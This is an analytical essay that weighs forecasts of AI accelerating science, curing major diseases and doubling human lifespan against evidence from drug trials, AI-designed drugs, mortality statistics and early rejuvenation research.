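In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a company with automated laboratories, described such a loop in *GPT-5 Lowers the Cost of Cell-Free Protein Synthesis*. The system searched for a cheaper recipe for making proteins with machinery extracted from cells. Over six rounds, it tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost by 40 per cent compared with the best earlier recipe, although the companies demonstrated this on only one protein. The system tested some 6,000 mixtures at once, so it had to wait for results only six times. AI can get around slow experiments in this way when each one is small and cheap.

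AI has also designed molecules for people to test. Swanson, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Virtual Lab of AI Agents Designs New SARS-CoV-2 Nanobodies*, set up a team of AI agents with roles such as immunologist and critic. The agents designed 92 small antibody fragments against the virus that causes COVID-19. Human scientists made and tested them, and two bound better to recent variants. Two good candidates are enough to make such a project worthwhile. No human team tackled this task or the protein recipe for comparison, so we can't tell how much time AI saved on either.

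Claims about new materials have held up less well. In 2023, researchers at the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, reported that it had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reanalyzed the data and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They thought about two-thirds of the reported successes were probably known compounds whose atoms were arranged in a less orderly way than the predictions assumed. The robots had mixed and heated the powders properly, but the software had misidentified the resulting compounds.

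Mathematicians can use a program such as Lean to check a doubtful proof within a day. Chemists have no equivalent and must make a doubtful sample again and examine it with better instruments. An AI that produces a thousand doubtful materials may therefore create more work for chemists than it saves. Running a laboratory also requires some of AI's weaker skills. Bengio, Clare and colleagues wrote in the *International AI Safety Report* (February 2026) that leading systems still had trouble reasoning about physical space and recovering from basic errors in long tasks.

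So the order of the fields fits the prediction, but waiting for experiments isn't the only possible explanation. Developers train models partly by letting them attempt problems and rewarding correct answers, which is easy when a computer can check them. Models have therefore had far more useful practice at mathematics, which also needs no experiments. The evidence so far doesn't show whether practice or waiting is the main reason. If it is practice, laboratory sciences could speed up considerably once robots or good simulations supply enough of it, but if it is waiting, better models will help them much less.

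### From papers to productivity

AI has increased the number of papers. In *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of AI-written text in preprints, papers that scientists post online before peer review. Scientists who started using AI went on to post about a third more papers in physics, mathematics and computing, and over 50% more in biology and the social sciences. AI also made good writing a less reliable sign of good research. Among papers written with its help, those with more sophisticated prose were less likely to be published in a journal.

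Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25 per cent of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4 per cent in April. Only 6 per cent credited it with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the rise may come from authors becoming more willing to admit using AI.

More papers can mean more knowledge, but they can also mean that scientists are writing up smaller findings or finishing weak papers more easily. The extra papers may also cover a slightly narrower range of topics, as Hao and colleagues found. One explanation is that AI draws researchers to subjects that already have plenty of data, which would help those subjects but do little for questions on which nobody has collected data.

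*Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024) seemed to offer direct evidence on the step from research to products, but its results are no longer considered reliable. The paper, by Aidan Toner-Rodgers, then a doctoral student at MIT, described a large company that had given an AI tool to randomly chosen groups among its thousand or so materials scientists. Scientists with the tool supposedly discovered 44 per cent more materials, filed 39 per cent more patents and produced 17 per cent more product prototypes. Well-known economists praised the study, which described the kind of experiment this debate needs. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings. The figures are therefore not usable as evidence, and neither is the plausible pattern of smaller gains at each stage from discovery to prototype.

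There is little sign so far that AI has sped up the economy as a whole. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". He estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3 per cent, but spending on buildings and equipment counts towards GDP even if the AI they house is useless.

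This is only weak evidence against the claim about designed minds. The October proofs were a month old when Furman wrote, and mathematics is a tiny part of the economy. Even a tenfold speed-up in research that began in 2026 would take years to show up in total factor productivity, because people have to turn the discoveries into products and others have to start using them. Medicine will be slower still, since drugs designed with AI's help have to go through the same trials as any others.

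## Ending disease

In 2024 Amodei forecast that AI would bring 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years. He listed what this might include: preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, cutting cancer cases and deaths by 95 per cent or more, curing most genetic disease and most mental illness, and preventing Alzheimer's. Some rare cancers would probably remain, and the damage Alzheimer's had already done might too. The 5 to 10 years would begin when powerful AI arrived. If it arrived early, Amodei thought all of this could happen 7 to 12 years after he wrote, or by late 2036.

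Amodei now makes this prediction without the "if". In a November 2026 video for investors, made before Anthropic's stock-market listing, he said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in less than a decade, according to Financial Express' *'Cancer, Alzheimer's will be relics of the past'*. The end date is still 2036, but he now expects what he considered the optimistic case in 2024. IBTimes UK's *AI Could Help Cure Cancer and Alzheimer's Faster* reports that in July 2026 he told STAT, a medical news site, that AI was not yet producing ten years of scientific progress a year, the pace his prediction requires.

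In a 2025 interview, Demis Hassabis, who runs both Google DeepMind and the drug company Isomorphic Labs, said that AI might help cure all disease "maybe within the next decade or so". *Will AI solve medicine?*, a podcast by Dattani and Trefethen on drug development, starts from this remark. In his own post about the interview, reprinted in ETV Bharat's *AI Could Cure All Diseases In 10 Years*, Hassabis wrote only "perhaps one day". *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by February 2026 he expected a "renaissance" after a shakeout of 10 or 15 years. That forecast covers more than medicine, but it fits poorly with an end to all disease by 2035.

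Amodei notes that cancer death rates have fallen by about 2 per cent a year for decades. At that pace they would fall by 64 per cent in 50 years and by 87 per cent in 100. That would prevent most cancer deaths, but reaching his figure of 95 per cent would take 148 years. Part of the past decline also came from people giving up smoking, which better drugs can't repeat.

### What would count

"Ending" a disease can mean preventing it, curing it or controlling it. Doctors can't cure HIV, but someone who starts daily pills early can expect a nearly normal lifespan. Preventing Alzheimer's would not help people who already have it.

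Cancer, heart disease, stroke and other noncommunicable diseases cause 74 per cent of deaths worldwide, as OpenAI pointed out in April 2026. Good treatments for a few dozen conditions could therefore save most of the lives at stake and still leave thousands of rare disorders unaddressed. Whether infectious diseases disappear everywhere or only in some places depends on poverty and inequality, according to Amodei.

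Hassabis's claim about "all disease" is far stronger than Amodei's list, which is itself stronger than a claim of effective treatment for most of what now kills people in rich countries. Fulfilling even the weakest of these claims would be an enormous achievement, and would mostly, though not entirely, require new drugs. The Roots of Progress, a newsletter about technological progress, suggests non-drug measures such as killing airborne germs with ultraviolet light and monitoring waste water for new infections.

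### From target to approval

To develop a drug for a lung disease, researchers look for a target, usually a protein that drives the disease, and chemists design a molecule that blocks it. Researchers then test the molecule in cells and animals. If the results are good, a company starts human trials, which normally have three phases, and then asks a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval.

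The success rates and trial durations below are averages for 2011 to 2020 from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group. The costs are averages that the economist Joseph DiMasi and colleagues published in 2016. The discovery time comes from *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*.

| Stage | Main question | Typical time | Cost per drug tested | Share that move on |
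|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Is there a molecule worth developing? | 3–5 years | varies widely | – |
| Phase 1 | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 2.3 years | $25 million | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Does it seem to work in patients? | 3.6 years | $59 million | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Does it work in a large trial? | 3.3 years | $255 million | 58% |
| Review | Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | 1.3 years | small by comparison | 91% |

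Multiplying the success rates gives the chance that a drug entering phase 1 reaches patients:

0.52 × 0.29 × 0.58 × 0.91 ≈ 8 per cent.

For each drug approved, companies pay for about thirteen drugs in phase 1, nearly seven in phase 2 and two in phase 3. That comes to about $1.2 billion, roughly 70 per cent of which they spend on drugs that fail.

Published durations differ because they include different things. OpenAI puts the trials at nearly 7.5 years, and NDTV Profit's *Cancer, Alzheimer's To Be Cured In 10 Years?* puts the whole process at 10 to 12 years. The table implies about 14 years, including the gaps between phases.

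AI can shorten drug discovery more than the other stages, since much of discovery is work at a computer followed by quick laboratory tests. It can also save months by finding eligible patients for trials or drafting the application for approval. Better predictions of which molecules are toxic would help more drugs pass phase 1. Success in phase 2 depends more on having chosen the right target, because many drugs work as designed but don't make patients better.

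There is good evidence that choosing better targets makes drugs more likely to succeed. In 2024 Minikel and colleagues found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed if human genetics linked their target to the disease. But however well a company chooses a target, it still has to wait for patients' outcomes, and a trial that follows people for a year takes at least that long.

### Instant discovery or better odds

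Given the averages above, a company that spends four years on discovery and then puts 100 drugs into trials would have 8 approved drugs 14½ years after it started.

If AI made discovery instantaneous, the same 8 drugs would arrive after 10½ years, so the process would be about 1.4 times as fast. If AI instead doubled the success rate without speeding up discovery, 16 drugs would arrive after 14½ years. Patients who are ill now might prefer the first improvement, but over the long run the second produces twice as many medicines. Instant discovery would also free the money spent on work before human trials, which by DiMasi's estimates is roughly 30 per cent of drug companies' research spending. If the company spent that money on trials, it could test about 145 drugs instead of 100, and 11 or 12 would succeed.

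At the average pace, though, neither improvement gets a newly discovered drug to patients within ten years. If the first drug fails and the next has to build on what researchers learned from it, the wait is more than twenty years. A forecast that the major diseases will be gone in less than a decade therefore depends mostly on how long trials take.

### AI-designed drugs in patients

Rentosertib is the most fully tested drug discovered by AI so far. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and makes breathing steadily harder. Insilico Medicine used AI to pick the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the molecule. According to *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, getting from the target to a candidate drug took about 18 months, a step that usually takes three to five years.

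*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the phase 2a trial, a small early version of phase 2. The researchers randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. Forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath, rose by an average of 98 ml in the 18 patients on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 ml in the 17 on placebo. The smallest change that matters to patients is about 80 ml, according to *TechBio 3.0*.

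A difference of 119 ml is promising, but the groups were tiny. The 95 per cent confidence interval is 11 to 186 ml for the highest dose and −116 to 76 ml for placebo. Combining these gives an interval for the difference from just below zero to about 240 ml, so chance could still explain the result. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Transitions Pharmaceutical Development* describes the 98 ml as an improvement over placebo, but it is the change within the treated group, and this error makes the evidence look firmer than it is.

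The trial's main purpose was to test safety. Seven of the 18 patients on the highest dose had serious adverse events, compared with three of the 17 on placebo, according to AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial*. Xu and colleagues attributed few of the serious events to the treatment, and those few occurred at similar rates in all groups. The trial was too small to show whether the highest dose raises the risk of serious events.

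Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had received rentosertib in a larger, phase 3 trial. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports that the trial plans to follow 320 patients at 47 centres in China for a year and compare how quickly they lose lung capacity. The lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of the trial if things go well. Insilico began looking for a target around 2019, so the whole process would take ten or eleven years. That is about four years less than the averages in the table imply, which is far short of a tenfold saving.

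Zasocitinib, a daily pill for the skin disease psoriasis, has got further. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) reports that in two phase 3 trials, 33 and 25 per cent of patients on the drug had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with about 1 per cent on placebo and 3 to 4 per cent on an older pill. In a later trial, the share with clear skin was more than 2.5 times as high as with Sotyktu, a rival drug, according to BioSpace's *Takeda's AI-designed pill bests BMS' Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. Takeda, the Japanese company that owns zasocitinib, expects the FDA's decision in the first quarter of 2027.

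Chance can't explain these results, but "AI-designed" overstates AI's role, because the chemists relied heavily on physics simulations of how molecules bind. The target was also well known, since Sotyktu blocks the same protein. Zasocitinib is good evidence that computers can help chemists make a better molecule for a proven target. The rentosertib trial should help answer the harder question of whether AI can find new targets that matter in patients.

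The record across many drugs is mixed. In a 2024 review cited by AJMC, Jayatunga and colleagues found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules had succeeded in phase 1 and 4 of 10 in phase 2. If those rates held and later stages went as usual, about 18 per cent of such drugs would reach patients instead of the usual 8. But with only ten drugs, the true phase 2 rate could plausibly be between 12 and 74 per cent, so the review can't show that AI has improved the odds in phase 2, where most drugs fail.

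Isomorphic Labs has no results from patients yet. CNA's *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* reports that Hassabis first said its drugs would be in trials by the end of 2025, then moved the date to the end of 2026. The company was still preparing its first drugs for trials when it announced $5 billion of new funding in November (Isomorphic Labs, 2026).

Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, has called the technology executives' timelines "complete BS". According to NDTV Profit, his reason was that around 50 AI companies, working on 10,000 compounds, had not independently produced one working drug. The word "independently" matters, because people helped to develop every drug described here. Dattani and Trefethen cite a more useful reason for caution from the biologist Claus Wilke. Papers from the 2000s gave the impression that several problems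 in protein design were solved, yet two decades later researchers were still working on all of them. Wilke thinks the successes came on problems that had plenty of data and were likely to be solved, which makes them a poor guide to the rest of biology.

### Whether trials could be much shorter

Amodei has an answer to the slowness of trials. He argues that they take so long largely because most new drugs barely work, and that a drug with a large effect could get through in about a year. The statistics partly support him. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a benefit, a simple trial needs roughly

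16 ÷ d²

patients in each group, where d is the drug's average benefit divided by the standard deviation of patients' outcomes. A weak drug with a d of 0.2 needs 400 patients per group, while one with a d of 1 needs only 16. Companies often spend years finding enough patients, so stronger drugs would save a lot of time.

Safety doesn't get easier to test in the same way. If a side effect strikes one patient in a thousand, researchers have to treat about 3,000 people to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. Some benefits are also slow to appear, however strong the drug is. Alzheimer's begins to change the brain a decade or more before symptoms, so a drug that stopped its earliest stage might prevent few diagnoses for years. Trials of the COVID-19 vaccines could show a benefit quickly because so many people were catching the virus.

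Researchers can avoid some of the waiting by measuring a surrogate endpoint, something that changes early and predicts the outcome patients care about. This worked for HIV, where the amount of virus in the blood reliably predicts whether treatment will keep people alive. It failed for heart-attack survivors with irregular heartbeats. Doctors in the 1980s gave them drugs that suppressed the irregular beats, expecting to prevent sudden deaths. When researchers later ran a large trial, 63 of the 755 patients taking either of two such drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo. AI may well find better surrogates in existing medical records, but somebody still has to check that changing the surrogate with a drug changes the outcome.

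Adaptive trials save time by letting researchers make changes as results come in, such as dropping a treatment that isn't working. In 2020 Britain's RECOVERY trial compared several COVID-19 treatments with one shared control group. Within about 100 days, its researchers found that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, reduced deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. They were this fast partly because they only had to follow each patient for 28 days. But researchers who check the data repeatedly are more likely to see a benefit that is only due to chance. Five checks at the usual 5 per cent threshold raise the chance of a false positive to about 14 per cent, so adaptive trials need stricter thresholds.

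Simulating patients is a more radical idea, but a modest form of it already works. A model predicts how each participant would have fared without the drug, which removes some of the random variation from the comparison. If the correlation between predicted and real outcomes is R, the trial needs a fraction R² fewer patients, or a quarter fewer when R is 0.5. The European Medicines Agency accepted a method of this kind in 2022. Replacing patients altogether would require a model that could predict what a new drug does in a human body, which is what researchers run trials to find out. Simulation has replaced experiments where the biology is simple enough. Since 2008, the FDA has accepted a computer model of type 1 diabetes in place of animal tests for software that controls insulin pumps.

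By the table's figures, even an instant review by regulators would save only 1.3 of the 10.5 years between phase 1 and approval. Letting companies sell drugs on less evidence would save more time. The FDA already does this for serious diseases, on condition that the company runs a further trial afterwards. Liu and colleagues looked in 2024 at 46 uses of cancer drugs that had been approved this way at least five years earlier. Later trials had confirmed that patients lived longer or better in only 43 per cent of them. Patients with no other options may reasonably accept those odds, but approving most drugs this way would put many medicines that don't work on the market. Amodei also suggests new jurisdictions with less bureaucracy around trials, which could cut delays without lowering the standard of evidence.

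Gene editing may change how treatments are tested. In 2025 doctors in Philadelphia treated a baby with a dangerous liver disorder, using a gene editor that they and their colleagues had built for his mutation in about six months. Afterwards he could eat more protein and needed less medication. A treatment made for one person can't go through a conventional trial, so FDA officials have proposed judging such therapies by their mechanism and by results in a handful of patients with different mutations. AI could make designing each editor much cheaper. But an edit is permanent, a mistake elsewhere in the DNA might cause cancer years later, and editors are much easier to get into the liver than into most other organs. Another limit is that the method suits disorders caused by a single faulty gene, which kill far fewer people than heart disease or most cancers.

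Together, these changes could plausibly bring a very effective drug to patients in two or three years instead of ten, at least for diseases whose progress doctors can measure early. They would help least with slow diseases, where outcomes take longest to appear, and with treatments for healthy people, where side effects are least acceptable. Alzheimer's prevention, one of Amodei's main hopes, has both problems.

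### After the cure

Edward Jenner tested the smallpox vaccine in 1796, and the last natural case of the disease occurred in 1977. According to OpenAI, smallpox killed 300 million people in the twentieth century, all of them more than a hundred years after Jenner's invention.

The final campaign against smallpox took only about ten years. By then, health workers had a freeze-dried vaccine that survived tropical heat and a forked needle that anyone could learn to use. They traced each outbreak and vaccinated the people around it. Smallpox was also unusually easy to eradicate because it had no animal host, its rash was easy to recognise, and one vaccination gave years of protection, a combination few other diseases share.

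Hepatitis C, a virus that slowly destroys the liver, shows that a cure can exist for years without reaching many of the people who need it. Business Today's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei predicts AI could eliminate most human illnesses* notes that new antiviral drugs cure about 95 per cent of patients. Amodei's father died of the disease only a few years before they appeared. Yet in 2022, almost a decade after the drugs came on the market, about 50 million people still had the virus and some 240,000 died of it, according to the World Health Organization. Only about a third of those infected had been diagnosed.

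This counts against Amodei's argument that medicines, unlike many other technologies, generally reach the people who need them once they exist. Price explains part of the failure. A course of treatment initially cost $84,000 in the United States, although generic versions now sell for as little as $60 in some countries. But even in the United States, which could afford the drugs, the public health agency estimated in 2023 that only about a third of people with a diagnosis had been cured.

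Egypt, a relatively poor country, once had one of the highest rates of hepatitis C in the world. Its government negotiated low drug prices, tested tens of millions of people and gave free treatment to those who had the virus. According to the WHO, the share of Egyptians infected fell from 10 per cent to 0.38 per cent in little more than a decade. AI could make a campaign like that cheaper to plan and run, but a government would still have to decide to search for patients.

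## Ending ageing

Even if every treatment on Amodei's list worked and reached everyone who needed it, people would still grow old. Curing the diseases of old age one at a time doesn't remove whatever makes old people prone to all of them. Slowing ageing would postpone all these diseases. *Tragedy and delight*, an essay on the ethics of slower ageing, points out that illness would become much rarer at any given age and people would live longer, perhaps far longer. Reversing ageing would go further and make an old body work like a younger one.

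"Longevity escape velocity" is the rate of medical progress that adds at least a year to people's remaining life expectancy for every year they live. Any mix of these treatments could in principle produce it. De Grey's *Escape Velocity* (2004) is an early statement of the idea. Several leading biologists then thought that medicine could lengthen life by perhaps 30 per cent. Leon Kass, an opponent of life extension, had replied that modest successes in science often lead to much larger ones, and de Grey agreed with him. On this view, the first treatments only have to keep people alive until better ones arrive.

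### Two forecasts

Amodei expects AI to deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, and he includes a doubling of the human lifespan, to about 150 years, in that progress. In January 2025 he called a doubling "not at all crazy", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans*. His main reason is that life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 years during the twentieth century, so another century of progress might double it again. He adds that some drugs lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25 to 50 per cent, and that some turtles live for 200 years. Once people live to 150, he thinks they may reach "escape velocity", the point at which medicine extends life faster than people age, though biology may not allow it.

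The trend gives weaker support than it seems to. Life expectancy rose by 35 years, and another 35 would bring it to 110. Most of the earlier gain came from saving children, and a child saved from measles may gain 70 years or more, while someone saved from a heart attack at 85 gains only a few. Amodei acknowledges this difference but still trusts the trend, because smooth trends in complicated things always combine very different advances.

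In October 2025 the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil said that people would reach escape velocity by "roughly 2032", according to MIT News, and he repeated the date in June 2026. Ynetnews notes that this isn't his first ambitious timeline. He estimates that people now get back about five months of life expectancy for every year they live, according to *AI generates youth* (2026), a blog post about one of his talks.

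Kurzweil reasons that computing and AI improve exponentially and that biology is becoming a branch of computing. He told Science Friday that AlphaFold had predicted the shapes of 200 million proteins perfectly, which overstates its accuracy. He also expects simulated "digital trials" to replace trials in people. His predicted date depends on this change, because a drug that enters human trials at the end of 2026 would, at the average pace, reach patients in 2037.

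### A risk that doubles every eight years

In 1825 the British actuary Benjamin Gompertz found that the risk of dying rises exponentially through most of adult life. At age x, the yearly risk is about

a × e^(bx),

where a sets the overall level and b sets how steeply the risk climbs. *A unifying theory of aging and mortality* fits this formula to American men between 2010 and 2019 and gets an a of 0.000058 and a b of 0.085. The risk then doubles every 0.693 ÷ 0.085 = 8.2 years. It is about 1 in 575 at age 40, 1 in 105 at 60 and 1 in 19 at 80.

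Halving the risk at every age would therefore delay its rise by only eight years, so a man of 68 would have the risk that a man of 60 has now. A tenfold cut would delay the rise by a little over three doublings, or about 27 years. The table shows what the formula implies for a man who is now 40.

| Change from age 40 onwards | Average age at death |
|---|---|
| None | 80 |
| Half the risk at every age | 88 |
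| A tenth of the risk at every age | 106 |
| Risk doubles every 16 years instead of every 8 | 105 |
| Risk stops rising | 615 |

If people's risk of dying stayed at 1 in 1,000 a year instead of rising with age, they would live another 1,000 years on average. That is roughly the risk for an American man in his early thirties. Half would die within about 690 years, mostly from accidents and the other causes that kill people in their thirties now.

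To raise the average lifespan to 150, medicine would have to cut the risk of death at every age about 420-fold if that risk still rose as steeply with age as it does now. Alternatively, it could slow ageing to less than a quarter of its present speed from the age of 40 onward.

The formula describes the data, but Kirkwood (2015), in *Deciphering death*, explains that biologists no longer regard it as a fundamental law, since other species follow other patterns and it fits less well at very old ages. This helps Amodei's case, because it means that biology in general does not require risk to double every eight years. In people, the rise seems to slow after about 80, though *Late-life mortality is underestimated because of data errors* attributes much of this to mistakes in the records. The dispute hardly affects the averages above, because few people now live long enough for it to matter.

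### What curing one disease adds

The same arithmetic shows why curing a major disease adds only a few years. If a disease causes a share s of deaths at every age, curing it multiplies the risk by 1 − s and adds about

ln(1 ÷ (1 − s)) ÷ b

years. Someone who escapes cancer at 75 still faces heart disease, dementia and pneumonia, and the risk of dying from most of these is climbing steeply too.

Official statisticians make this calculation using the actual death rates at each age. The American figures below come from *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001* (2013), and the Taiwanese ones are government figures reported by the Taipei Times (2024).

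| Disease removed | Share of deaths | Official estimate of years gained | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease, United States | 31% | almost 4 | 4.4 |
| Cancer, United States | 22% | more than 3 | 2.9 |
| Cancer, Taiwan | 26% | 3.5 | 3.5 |

The gains are similar in Japan, where people live longer. Japan's Ministry of Health, Labour and Welfare estimates that in 2025 removing cancer would have added 3.1 years to life expectancy for men and 2.7 for women. Removing heart disease would have added 1.4 and 1.1 years, and removing stroke a little over half a year for each. Together these diseases would kill about four in ten of the children born that year, yet the separate gains add up to only about five years for men and four for women, though removing all three at once would add somewhat more. For a Japanese girl born in 2025, the most likely cause of death is old age.

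So nearly all of Amodei's medical forecasts could come true with life expectancy still well below 100. His separate prediction of a doubled lifespan depends on treatments for ageing itself.

### The speed that escape velocity requires

A person's remaining life expectancy stops shrinking when medicine lowers the risk of death at each age as fast as ageing raises it. With a b of 0.085, the risk at each age has to fall by about 8 per cent every year.

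Amodei puts the fall in cancer deaths at about 2 per cent a year. If deaths from all causes fell that fast, average lifespan would rise by nearly three months a year. Compressing a century of that progress into a decade would cut the risk of death 7.5-fold and raise the 40-year-old's average age at death from 80 to 103. On these numbers, a lifespan of 150 would take about 300 years of progress, so the compressed century alone wouldn't be enough. Amodei could still be right, because a treatment for ageing could break the trend completely.

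Escape velocity would also do less for people who are already old. If medicine only just kept pace with ageing, everyone's yearly risk of dying would stay where it was when progress reached that speed. A man of 60 could expect to live about another hundred years. A man of 80 would keep his risk of 1 in 19, and half of such men would die within 13 years.

### Life expectancy so far

Bonnet, Alliger and colleagues (2026), in *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, measured gains in life expectancy in 450 regions of Western Europe. In the 1990s men gained about 100 days a year and women about 72. By 2018–19, just before the COVID-19 pandemic, the gains had fallen to 55 and 35 days. Japan did better in 2025, according to *Japan Average Life Expectancy Rises in 2025*, but its gains of about three months for men and slightly less for women were still well below Kurzweil's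 five months.

The demographer Jay Olshansky told TIME (2024) that he and his colleagues predicted in 1990 that gains in life expectancy would slow, because medicine would run out of early deaths to prevent while bodies went on ageing. In 2024 Olshansky and three co-authors examined the eight countries with the highest life expectancy and found that gains had shrunk considerably since 1990. They concluded that radical life extension was implausible this century. According to the German sports-medicine journal sportärztezeitung, they expected at most 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men to reach 100 unless medicine could substantially slow ageing.

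Life expectancy in a single year can mislead because it combines the death rates of people born at very different times. Andrade, Camarda and Pifarré i Arolas (2025), in *Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, instead followed people by year of birth in 23 rich countries. In the leading country, life expectancy rose by 0.46 years with each birth year from 1900 to 1938. Had that continued, people born in 1980 would live to 100 on average. Six forecasting methods put the gain at 0.22 to 0.29 years per birth year for people born between 1939 and 2000, and none of these groups is forecast to reach an average of 100.

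When Andrade and colleagues tested the methods on people born between 1919 and 1938, some proved too pessimistic, but the errors were too small to explain the whole slowdown. Over half of the slowdown arises because deaths before the age of five are already so rare in these countries that reducing them further would add little. In Switzerland, doubling the forecast pace of improvement brings the gain to only 0.32 years, compared with 0.52 for the earlier generations.

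None of this shows that people are near a biological limit. In Bonnet and colleagues' data, men's life expectancy in the longest-lived tenth of regions was still rising by 77 days a year in the 2010s, although women's gains there fell from 66 days a year to 44. Much of the slowdown elsewhere is associated with deaths between the ages of 55 and 74, many of which medicine can already prevent. Predictions of a limit have also often been wrong. In 1928 the American statistician Louis Dublin calculated that life expectancy could not go much above 65, a level women in New Zealand had already passed. Record life expectancy for women then kept rising by about three months a year.

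Advocates of life extension object to extrapolating from past gains at all. The blog Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* argues that those gains came from treating the symptoms of ageing, so they say little about treatments aimed at its causes. This is a fair criticism of "implausible this century", and Olshansky and his co-authors allow for the exception themselves. But it gives no reason to expect such treatments to succeed, and Amodei can't use it without giving up his argument from the trend, so the case has to rest on what biologists can do to ageing now.

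### Mice and reprogrammed cells

*Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five* notes that silencing one gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan. Mice gain less. Their largest well-established gains come from mutations that block growth hormone, which often lengthen their lives by 40 per cent or more. One mouse with such a mutation died in 2003 about a week before its fifth birthday, while ordinary laboratory mice live for two to three years. But the mutations act from before birth and stunt the animals, so they aren't a model for treating adults.

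Of the drugs tested against ageing, rapamycin has the best record. Doctors normally use it to prevent the rejection of transplanted organs. American laboratories that test the same drugs in parallel have found that it lengthens the lives of mice by up to about a quarter, even when treatment starts in middle age. Combining it with a second drug has raised the gain to around 30 per cent. Some of the gain may come from preventing cancer, since cancer kills most laboratory mice and rapamycin slows tumours. Gains also seem to shrink in longer-lived animals. For example, eating much less lengthens the lives of many mice considerably, but only one of two long studies in rhesus monkeys found longer survival.

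Partial reprogramming is a more ambitious approach. In 2006 the biologist Shinya Yamanaka found four genes that can turn an adult cell back into a stem cell. Switching some of them on briefly seems to make old cells behave like young ones without changing what type of cell they are. In 2020 David Sinclair's laboratory at Harvard used three of the genes to restore sight in old mice and in mice with glaucoma, a disease of the optic nerve.

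In 2024 the company Rejuvenate Bio reported that the same three genes had more than doubled the remaining lifespan of very old mice, but the treated mice's total lifespan rose by only about 7 per cent. The mice were 124 weeks old at the start. Half of the untreated mice died within 9 weeks, and half of the treated mice died within about 18.

In August 2025 OpenAI and Retro Biosciences, a longevity company, reported that they had used a specialised language model to redesign two of Yamanaka's proteins. In human cells in a dish, the new versions raised markers of reprogramming to more than 50 times the level reached with the natural ones. That is a large improvement for making stem cells, but it may not be one for treating a living person, because the danger there is reprogramming a cell too far.

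### Human trials in 2026

A person first received a partial reprogramming treatment in 2026, in a trial described in *World-first* (Ledford, 2026). Life Biosciences, which Sinclair co-founded, plans to treat up to 12 people with glaucoma and later some with another disease of the optic nerve. A harmless virus carries the three genes into nerve cells at the back of the eye. The genes work only while the patient takes an antibiotic, so doctors can switch them off.

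Life Biosciences (2026) announced results for the first three patients in October. After 56 days, none had a serious side effect, and the trial's safety board recommended tripling the dose. Two did better on a test of their field of vision. At more than a quarter of the points tested, they could see lights at least 2.5 times dimmer than before. But the trial has no placebo group, people often improve at this test with practice, and three patients are too few to show much about safety.

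Success in the eye would also leave most of the problem unsolved. An optic nerve contains about a million nerve cells, while the body has trillions of cells that a treatment for ageing might have to reach. If one treated cell in a billion turned cancerous, treating an eye would almost never cause a tumour, but treating the whole body would cause thousands. The chief scientist told Ledford that the company was not attempting whole-body rejuvenation at this point.

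Researchers have hardly tested rapamycin against human ageing. The PEARL trial, published in 2025, gave just over a hundred healthy people low doses of the drug or a placebo for 48 weeks. It found no significant change in abdominal fat, its main outcome, and was far too small and short to measure survival.

### Proof without waiting for people to die

If a drug immediately halved the risk of death, a trial of 3,000 people aged 60, half of them on a placebo, would show a clear difference after about three years. A drug that slows ageing is much harder to test, because both groups start with the same risk of death and their risks diverge only gradually.

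If a drug halved the speed of ageing from the age of 60, the average man would eventually gain about eleven years of life. In a trial starting at that age, by the Gompertz formula, 5.8 per cent of the placebo group and 5.2 per cent of the treated group would die within five years. The trial would need about 46,000 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. After ten years the death rates would be 13.9 and 11.2 per cent, and 4,500 people would be enough. A trial in older people would give an answer sooner, but the drug might work less well in them.

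Showing that people live to 150 would take much longer. Someone who started treatment at 60 in 2036 would turn 150 in 2126. Amodei concedes in a footnote that medicine might double the human lifespan within his timeframe of 5 to 10 years without anyone knowing yet.

This is why he thinks the most important requirement may be a reliable biomarker of ageing, a measurement that shows within months whether a treatment is working. It would have to keep tracking ageing even when researchers try to improve patients' readings. A drug might change the biomarker without affecting ageing, much as the heart drugs of the 1980s suppressed irregular heartbeats but killed patients.

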